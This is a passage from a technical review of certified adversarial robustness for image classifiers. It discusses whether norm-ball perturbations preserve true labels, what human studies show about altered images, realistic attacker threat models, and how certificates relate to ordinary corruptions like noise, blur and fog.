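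Networks without robust training did better on these digits. On the 21 automatically generated digits whose label changed at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the judges on 33%, while a network trained against L∞ attacks of that size agreed on none. Binary-ABS, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, agreed on 8% of the 37 digits whose label changed at 0.4, although it had reached 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at that radius. This rounding removes small attacks, but it also removes a new stroke of brightness 0.4 before the network can use it.

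Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this, since all the networks scored 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the gap to what MNIST leaves out. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a digit with a faint second stroke may never appear in the test set. A network can therefore succeed with features that predict the label only within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains so under L∞ changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

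Training on rotated and shifted digits raised agreement with the judges, but networks trained on these digits to resist large L∞ changes still did worse than the ordinary network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method then available reduced invariance errors without losing robustness in the usual sense.

### Why a better distance is hard to write

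In principle, a different distance formula could solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. With an aligned distance, a ball of the right radius around each input would contain its whole class and nothing else.

The Lp norm of a change to a photograph is a poor guide to whether the photograph's label should change. Jacobsen and colleagues compare two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. An almost invisible alteration has an L2 norm of 24.3, while one that replaces the tennis ball with a strawberry has an L2 norm of 23.2. Any L2 ball around the original photograph that is large enough to include the almost invisible alteration therefore also includes the strawberry, which should get a different label.

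Lemma 4 in the 2020 paper states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance for digits, someone could keep one correctly labelled example of each digit and classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 5, alignment guarantees that the stored 5 is closer than the other nine examples, so the method never makes a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, defined as 0 between two images that the classifier puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

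The lemma rules out a simple distance formula that always matches the true labels, unless the task has an equally simple solution. It still allows useful balls. A ball of radius ε requires only that the true label stay constant within ε, which is a much weaker condition than alignment, though the ball leaves out many inputs of the same class. The lemma also allows distances that are right most of the time, because the same construction would turn them into classifiers that are right most of the time, and those already exist.

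### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Some test images are ambiguous before anyone alters them. MNIST contains a 0 that could also pass for a 6. If a tiny change moves the network's answer from 0 to 6, a verifier reports a violation, even though an expert might accept either answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Their oracle returns a set of acceptable labels instead of one, and they call a counterexample a false positive if the network's answer to it is in the set.

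They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks, at L∞ radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. In place of the expert, they polled nine other classifiers for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that roughly 30% of them gave. By this measure, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

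The polled classifiers were an imperfect substitute for human judgment. Afzal and colleagues checked all 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network at 0.03 by hand and found that 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, while 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. Those corrections give 79 false positives, or 11.4% of the counterexamples, although the paper reports 12.86%.

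As a remedy, they propose a weaker specification that lets the network give inputs in the ball any label the polled classifiers accept for the original image. For the same network and radius, this raised the number of images proved robust from 294 to 307 and cut the share of false positives to 3.2%. The gain is modest because nearly nine in ten of the original counterexamples were real errors. At these radii, most violations of the usual property are labels that a person would also call wrong.

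### What people see in altered photographs

Digits are simple enough to redraw by hand, but for photographs the evidence comes from showing people altered images. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) divided participants into three groups. The first saw original CIFAR-10 images, the second saw images altered to fool a network while preserving their appearance, and the third saw images with alterations of the same size meant to disrupt their appearance.

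| Size of change | Original | Appearance preserved | Appearance disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages measure how often participants chose the correct class. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25/255, or about three times the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

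Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether images attacked within the standard radius keep their original label. Their best network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, counted as invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the attack had produced a recognizable picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

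The panel was small, with three judges from one team, and some of these images were hard even before the attack. But the judges were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, so most of the difficulty came from the attack. The 7.3% may underestimate how many balls contain an invalid image, because the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people, and nobody examined the 7,371 images on which the attacks failed. If people classified all of those correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%.

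Some informal evidence also comes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two images that an attack had altered by at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people recognized over 80% of images altered by 8/255 as altered, though people can notice a change and still assign the image to the same class.

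Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested larger photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed people ImageNet pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The pictures had been altered by an L2 distance of up to 30, guided by a network trained to be robust at radius 3. At 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers chose a target category in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Random changes of the same size left people's answers intact, as did changes guided by a network without robust training. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

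These results suggest that as networks become more robust, a larger share of the attacks that still succeed will change the true label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) derives this in a simplified model. An attack on an ordinary network can use features only weakly related to the label, so the true label stays the same, whereas an attack on a robust network has to change the features that largely determine the label.

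Robust networks still place the boundaries between classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' result is partly due to the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice, so their average must be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.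 The pictures do not lie in norm balls around photographs, so the study does not test any particular certificate.

### Does a small enough radius avoid the problem?

The usual reply is that a sensible ε is too small to change the true label. The best support comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes. The paper excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

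| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every example and robust within r of it. That classifier gives each input the class of the nearest example. If x′ lies within r of an example x, every example of another class is at least 2r from x, and so at least r from x′. So x′ gets the same class as x, apart from possible ties at exactly r. At typical radii, a classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these datasets.

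However, the measurements cover only images in the datasets, and a ball contains many other images that people could label. Half the MNIST distance is 0.369, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the correct label of 26% of digits by editing the images by hand at 0.3. Half the CIFAR-10 distance is 0.106, or about 27/255, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found recognizable pictures of the wrong class at 8/255. Class separation is therefore not a safe way to choose ε. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets ε at half the smallest distance and acknowledges that this value comes from the dataset, not from physical knowledge of which changes are imperceptible.

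Every image in the ball should get the same label for MNIST at 0.1 if the original digit is clear, because a new stroke can reach only a tenth of full brightness. The same is probably true for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for ImageNet at the L2 radii of 1 to 3 common in certification, since the changes that Gaziv and colleagues found so effective at altering people's labels were at least ten times larger. It is not true for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 or for many MNIST digits at 0.3. Gowal and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of about 92% on MNIST at 0.3. If the 50 hand-altered digits are representative, at least 18% of all digits have both a certificate at that radius and an image in the ball that people would label differently.

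A smaller radius covers fewer harmless changes. If the limit on each pixel's change drops from 8/255 to 2/255, the certificate no longer covers the many harmless changes in between, and a slight rotation falls far outside either ball. A single radius for a whole dataset also has to be small enough for the images whose correct label changes most easily, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were easier to turn into each other than others. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate limit for each image, but setting it would take either human judgement every time or an automatic way to find where the correct label changes.

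A small radius also doesn't prevent invariance errors beyond the ball, and robust training can make them more common. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained against L∞ attacks of 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under attacks of 0.3. Yet when perturbations of 0.3 or 0.4 changed a digit's true label, this network agreed with the judges less often than a network with no robust training.

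## Do real attackers keep to small perturbations?

Researchers often justify norm-ball robustness as a defence against attackers. This justification depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The ball is the right specification only if the attacker has to stay inside it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made the first full case that real attackers don't have to. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the earlier *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the error rate inside a norm ball as a measure of robustness.

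Gilmer and colleagues describe the problem studied in most research on defences as a game. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the same source as the test data, adds a change whose Lp norm is at most ε, and wins if the classifier misclassifies the result. They inferred these rules from the evaluations in well over fifty papers, many of which never state them.

The game assumes that somebody else chooses the starting input and that the altered version must stay close to it. To check these assumptions against real systems, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

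- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. A photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that would look genuine to a person.
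- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content or payload, such as a picture of any cat, or a program that does the intended damage.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

The norm-ball game most closely resembles indistinguishable perturbation, but the match is poor. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm. If the photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, the L∞ change is 1, the largest possible.

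Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may avoid blame or keep using the same trick for longer. But an attacker who cannot find an invisible change that works can make a visible one, or start from a different input.

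### Stop signs, pirated video, spam and malware

| Attack | Source of the input | What the attacker must preserve | Fit with a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | A sign already on the street | Nothing | None |
| Pirated video | The original broadcast | A watchable picture | None, since cropping is a large change |
| Image spam | The spammer | A readable advertisement | None, since there is no original image |
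| Spam text | The spammer | A readable advertisement | Partial, since L0 can count changed words |
| Malware | The malware's author | A working program | None, since the whole file can change |

The altered stop sign was probably the most common example in papers on defences. In a well-known version, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* assumes an attacker who cannot control a car's systems but can alter the objects around it, in this case by putting carefully designed stickers on the sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same person could put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to be safe at an intersection where it detects no sign. An attacker might still prefer stickers because a city would soon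 replace a fallen sign, but that is a reason to make the stickers look like ordinary graffiti, which can cover much of a sign.

In the video example, someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and a classifier compares streams with the original broadcast. The attacker has a fixed starting point, as the norm-ball game assumes, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with obvious changes. Pirates crop the picture, film a television screen or hide a film inside a 360-degree video.

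Spammers write their own messages, so there is no original for the message to stay close to. Some put the advertisement in an image and design the whole image to get past the filter. Others misspell the words that filters look for. Gilmer and colleagues accept one norm-based threat model for spam as realistic, the L0 limit in a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. L0 makes sense for text if each input entry records whether a certain word appears, because a spammer can swap some words, but each swap risks spoiling the advertisement.

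Malware authors can change anything in the file as long as the program still runs and does its damage. Two papers proposed defences against small L0 changes to a list of features extracted from a malicious file. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would start from a random malicious file and then limit the number of changes to the defender's features. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the payload and randomize the code that decrypts it. In the talk *Attacks That Matter*, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems and listed malware as a case where Lp perturbations don't matter.

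Human review makes some subtle attacks pointless. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person can check the photograph and see the correct number. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, since a human reviewer could not read the plate either.

### What attackers do to deployed classifiers

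Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, and they argue mostly from what a sensible attacker would do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what attackers did against a commercial system that uses several image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then worked out how each page had confused the system.

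The attackers used simple tactics. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Apruzzese and colleagues could not be certain, but they concluded that the attackers had probably guessed what would work rather than computed it from a network's gradients.

The sample could easily have missed small perturbations. It contained only pages on which the system was unsure, so a page that fooled it completely would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also chose the pages by eye, so they could not have picked out changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that crude, visible tactics are common and sometimes work, but weak evidence that attackers never use subtle ones.

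A 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows that a norm can be a very poor measure of an attack. Contestants received the HTML code of ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Four teams got every page past every detector. Their changes had size zero when measured on the displayed page, but the code that the detectors read could change a great deal. The winners used expert knowledge of HTML and needed only 320 queries to the detectors.

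Incident records contain few attacks of the kind that researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Even these counts may overstate real attacks, because the database also includes a news report about the stop-sign stickers, which were a research demonstration. But successful attacks may also go unnoticed or unreported. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats collecting and classifying incidents as groundwork. Its categories range from jailbreaks of language models to stickers on road signs and adversarial clothing, but they don't show how often such attacks occur.

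Surveys of practitioners suggest the same thing. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning, and their main worry was tampering with training data. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that several research groups have found a gap between the threats in papers and those in practice, but it relies on earlier studies, including a 2021 survey of practitioners, so it adds little new measurement. Surveys also record what defenders worry about, which may differ from what attackers do.

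### Sticker attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct recent test of physical attacks. The team tried three published methods for hiding a road sign from a classifier, including the original sticker method, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the team designed the stickers on two public networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits, and one recognized both. That made five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pair, method and network.

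Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The papers that introduced the methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for stickers transferred from one network to another. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car model, and they worked in all three runs.

Wang and colleagues found that the cars' memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four car models remembered a sign until they had passed its location. After seeing a sign for one second, they still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognize the sign, while an attack that plants a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack works half the time at each of five independent moments, it hides a real sign with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and plants a fake one with probability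 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When the team rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the whole network.

Memory cannot explain all the attacks' failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The team drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park, ran each combination only three times, and had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public. The 6.67% is therefore not an estimate of how often such attacks would succeed in traffic.

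The stickers cover part of a sign with strong colours, so they are large changes in L∞ and lie far outside the balls that verifiers usually certify. If memory protected some of the cars, a proof about the classifier alone would leave out the part of the system that protected them.

### Certificates for inputs that someone has already altered

Cullen and colleagues warn against computing a certificate for every input a system receives and treating a large radius as a sign of safety. The certified radius limits only how close the nearest input with a different predicted class can be, so an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for the wrong class. Papers often describe the radius as a limit on how close the nearest adversarial example can be, which assumes that the input itself is unaltered and correctly classified.

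For example, the two-input network from the first section classifies (0.8, 0.45) as class 1, by a margin of 0.1. Suppose class 1 is correct and an attacker raises the second input to 0.8. The network now assigns class 2 to the new point and to everything within an L∞ distance of 0.3 of it. A verifier given (0.8, 0.8) can therefore certify any radius below 0.3, and the certificate contains no sign of the attack.

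The certificate did not rule out the attack because the attack moved the input by 0.35, more than the certified radius. If the change had been smaller than that radius, the original input would lie inside the certified ball around the received input, and the network would give both inputs the same class. So a certificate for a received input does rule out an attack that changed the answer, but only if something else limits the attacker to changes smaller than the radius, and most of the cases above have no such limit.

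Cullen and colleagues also give an extreme example, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Randomized smoothing certifies every input at a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ, but the smoothed classifier would be right only 10% of the time with ten equally common classes.

A certificate in one norm may also offer little protection against an attacker who works in another. Cullen and colleagues show that an L2 certificate of radius r on an input with d entries covers all L∞ changes only up to size r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 1, that limit is about 0.018, or fewer than five brightness levels out of 255.

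Certificates can even help an attacker who sees them, because the radius marks a region with no adversarial examples, which the attacker can then skip. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They acknowledge the argument that an incomplete guarantee is better than none, but they worry that users will hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections.

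### The case for the simpler game

Defenders of the norm ball can reply that robustness inside it is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can submit any image can submit a slightly altered photograph, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against attackers with more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues use the same logic to spot faulty experiments. If a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker, the researchers probably ran the stronger attack badly.

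This reply works only if the attacker can make every change in the ball. Someone with stickers cannot adjust every pixel that a car's camera records. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) deals with a similar limit in classifiers that detect attacks from records of network traffic. A remote attacker can choose some features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and the destination port, but not how the other computer responds. Li therefore adds noise only to the features that the attacker controls directly. On a dataset with 14 such features, the share of inputs on which the classifier abstained fell from as much as 68% to 8%.

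Most of the improvement came from using the same kind of noise in training and certification, not from choosing the right features. When the training matched, smoothing a random selection of features came within two percentage points on average. The radius is also hard to connect to what an attacker can do. Some of the 14 features are flags, and an attacker can flip one from 0 to 1, a change of size 1, while Li's median certified radii range from about 0.45 to 0.96. Li knew from the setting which features an attacker can change, but an attacker who can set them at will has no reason to keep the changes small.

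We also learn little about a classifier from the fact that it meets the minimum. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.3, using changes that left the digit readable. When they altered only background pixels, by any amount, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and typically found an error within six tries.

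Training a network for norm-ball robustness can make a cruder attack easier. In the test set attack, as Gilmer and colleagues call it, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. In the 2026 competition, the standard CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker who submits three at random has an 81% chance of getting at least one error.

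Goodfellow's co-authors concluded from this that a classifier with more errors should generally be assumed less secure. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. He thought designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose the classifier that does best on the resulting mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs.

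A rough calculation shows how common attacks inside the ball must be before the 2026 networks do better overall than an ordinary one. Suppose that all errors are equally bad, and that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 95% of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. The standard 2026 network for 8/255 gets 57.19% of unaltered images right and has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. If certified accuracy is taken as its accuracy under attack, it does better overall only when more than about 52% of inputs come from attackers who stay inside the ball. The standard network for 2/255 gets 83.54% of unaltered images right and has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, so its break-even point is about 15%. Few applications are likely to face that many such attackers, though a designer might still choose one of these networks if a successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

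The best argument for the norm ball concerns research rather than security. Gilmer and colleagues concede that its exact rules made it easy for researchers to build on one another's work. The rules did not prevent false progress. Better attacks later showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported, though those defences had relied on tests with particular attacks, not on proofs. Catherine Olsson, then a researcher at Google Brain, defended small perturbations as a proof of concept in an essay that Unangst (2019) quotes in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. If a system is safe only when its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, a single small perturbation that causes one shows that the system is unsafe, even if no attacker would use it.

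### A contest without a norm ball

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to write equally exact rules for attackers who face no limit on distance. They proposed a contest in which a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could study the classifier's code and weights and then submit any image. An attacker would win with a single image if human judges agreed unanimously that it clearly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently named the other. The classifier could abstain when unsure, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. The first classifier to go undefeated for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

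These rules replace the norm with human judgement, which solves the problem of labels that change inside the ball. But no verifier can prove that a model succeeds at the task, because nobody has a mathematical description of all the images that people would call a bird. If a model survived for 90 days, that would show only that nobody had found a mistake in that time.

The organizers of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* planned to open the contest once someone had solved a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two of the attacks made small pixel changes, and the third rotated and shifted the images. According to the contest's scoreboard, an ordinary ImageNet network scored 1.6% on one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% on all three, not counting the 20% of images on which it was least confident. The contest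 appears never to have opened. According to its page in November 2025, the organizers were still checking that entry and preparing the launch, but the project's code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's listing, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*.

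## How much of ordinary variation does a certificate cover?

Most changes in a deployed classifier's inputs come from ordinary events, such as a camera moving slightly, fog coming in, or a hospital buying a new scanner, rather than from an attacker. A certificate covers such a change only if the changed input stays inside the ball, and many everyday changes are too large.

In a 28 by 28 image, the size of an MNIST digit, with a black left half (0) and a white right half (1), moving the edge one column to the left turns 28 black pixels white. The L∞ change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 change is √28, or about 5.3. Changing every pixel by 0.3, so that black becomes 0.3 and white becomes 0.7, gives a larger L2 change (0.3 × √784 = 8.4) but an L∞ change of only 0.3. The table lists two more changes to the same image.

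| Change | L∞ | L2 | Inside an L∞ ball of radius 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the edge one column | 1 | 5.3 | No |
| Rotate the edge by 5 degrees | 1 | 3.6 | No |
| Blur by averaging each three neighbouring columns | 0.33 | 2.5 | No |
| Move every pixel 0.3 towards grey | 0.3 | 8.4 | Yes |

A certificate at this radius covers the loss of 60% of the image's contrast but not a shift of one pixel. The shift falls outside the ball because the image has sharp edges. If the brightness rose from black to white in four equal steps, a one-column shift would change 112 pixels by 0.25 each and stay inside the ball.

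Using L2 instead doesn't help much. An L2 ball needs a radius of 5.3 to include the shifted edge, and a ball that large can also contain a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues turned MNIST digits into other digits by altering about 26 pixels, an L2 change of at most 5.1.

Photographs have the same problem. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255, 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The picture still showed a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change of colour saturation, but the fourth change turned it into an image of another class. Any L∞ ball around the original photograph that is large enough to include the blurred image also includes the fourth image.

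Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the direction of a change to an image as well as its size. It measures how far the change moves the image along any of the directions towards training images of other classes. Blur and noise get low scores because they don't move the image far towards another class. The measure requires labelled examples, but no information about where the classifier will run.

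### Noise, blur and fog

Training a network for robustness inside the ball may also make it more robust outside, where no certificate applies. Random noise is the best-understood case. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that increasing L2 robustness provably increases robustness to random noise. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies 0.3 away in L2 distance. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries has an L2 length of about 5.5, far more than 0.3. But almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. The movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the noisy image crosses it with probability Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. No similar calculation exists for blur or fog, which don't spread their changes evenly over all directions.

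Researchers rely on tests for these. CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, contains 75 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, covering 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital damage) at five levels of severity. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) used it to compare several kinds of training, including training on every corruption except the one being tested.

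| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 95% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 82% | 94% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 85% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 69% | 90% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 93% |
| Speckle noise | 70% | 82% | 94% |

Adversarial training helped a lot with noise and some kinds of blur. Training on other realistic corruptions helped more in every row, though some of those corruptions are very similar to the one tested, such as shot noise and speckle noise.

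Changes in weather and lighting are harder to cover. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that classifiers certified by randomized smoothing lost accuracy sharply on brightness changes, fog, frost, snow and low contrast. Networks trained against attacks, without certificates, remained accurate on the same images, so the images could still be classified. The details of training also matter. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that one smoothing method improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while another, which also trained on attacks, did no better than training on Gaussian noise. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), adversarial training left a network's accuracy on common corruptions about the same.

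Robustness at a large radius can conflict with recognizing low-contrast images, such as digits seen through fog. Suppose fog leaves the strokes of a digit only 0.3 brighter than the background. A blank image is then within L∞ distance 0.3 of the digit. A faint 3 and a faint 5 are both that close to the same blank image, so no network can classify both correctly and be robust at 0.3 around each. Training on clear digits doesn't require robustness around faint ones, but a network that has become insensitive to differences of 0.3 may also fail to detect a faint digit.

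*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) is the broadest test of certified training. It tested networks trained with six certified methods and two adversarial ones, at L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3, on MNIST-C, which contains 15 corruptions that none of the networks had seen. Certified training usually did better than ordinary training, but both it and adversarial training failed on changes of brightness. The effects tended to be large, whether good or bad. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their outlines, and worse on images with a stripe across them.

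A certificate at 0.3 covers any uniform brightening of up to 0.3, so a large loss of accuracy on brightened digits must come from brightening by more than that. Mao and colleagues also found that a method's rank in certified accuracy was a poor guide to its rank on the corruptions, so choosing the network with the highest certified accuracy would not reliably give the one that is most accurate on corrupted images.

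Their measure is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on the originals. This is a fair comparison on MNIST, because every method scores about 98% or 99% on the originals. They also report better ratios for certified training on CIFAR-10-C, but the ratio can be misleading there. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 91.27% of the original images correctly, while their most accurate certified network for radius 8/255 classifies 54.28% correctly. Even if fog or blur didn't reduce the certified network's accuracy at all, the ordinary network would still be more accurate as long as it kept at least 60% of its original accuracy.

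Medical images provide the strongest recent evidence that robust training can help. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five datasets of small medical images, with and without adversarial training at an L∞ radius of 4/255. They tested the networks on versions of the images with changed contrast, added noise, blur and compression damage. The table gives class-averaged accuracy for two of the datasets, one of tissue samples and one of retinal scans.

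| Dataset | Training | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on damaged images in four of the five datasets, but not in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. The training also lowered accuracy on original images by 2 to 12 percentage points. The adversarially trained network does better overall if more than about 37% of tissue images, or about 24% of retinal scans, are as damaged as those in the test. To choose between the networks, a clinic would need to know how often its equipment produces such images.

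To test an explanation, Mouton and colleagues also altered training images slightly so that a network gave them randomly chosen wrong labels, then trained a second network on the altered images and wrong labels. Every image would look mislabelled to a person, yet the second network classified 59% of real tissue images correctly, against 11% for guessing. So medical images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't interpret. An ordinary network relies on these patterns, which help until blur or noise disturbs them. Adversarial training pushes the network towards coarser features. The study did not compare adversarial training with training directly on blurred and noisy images, which might have closed part of the gap with less computation.

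### Data from a new source

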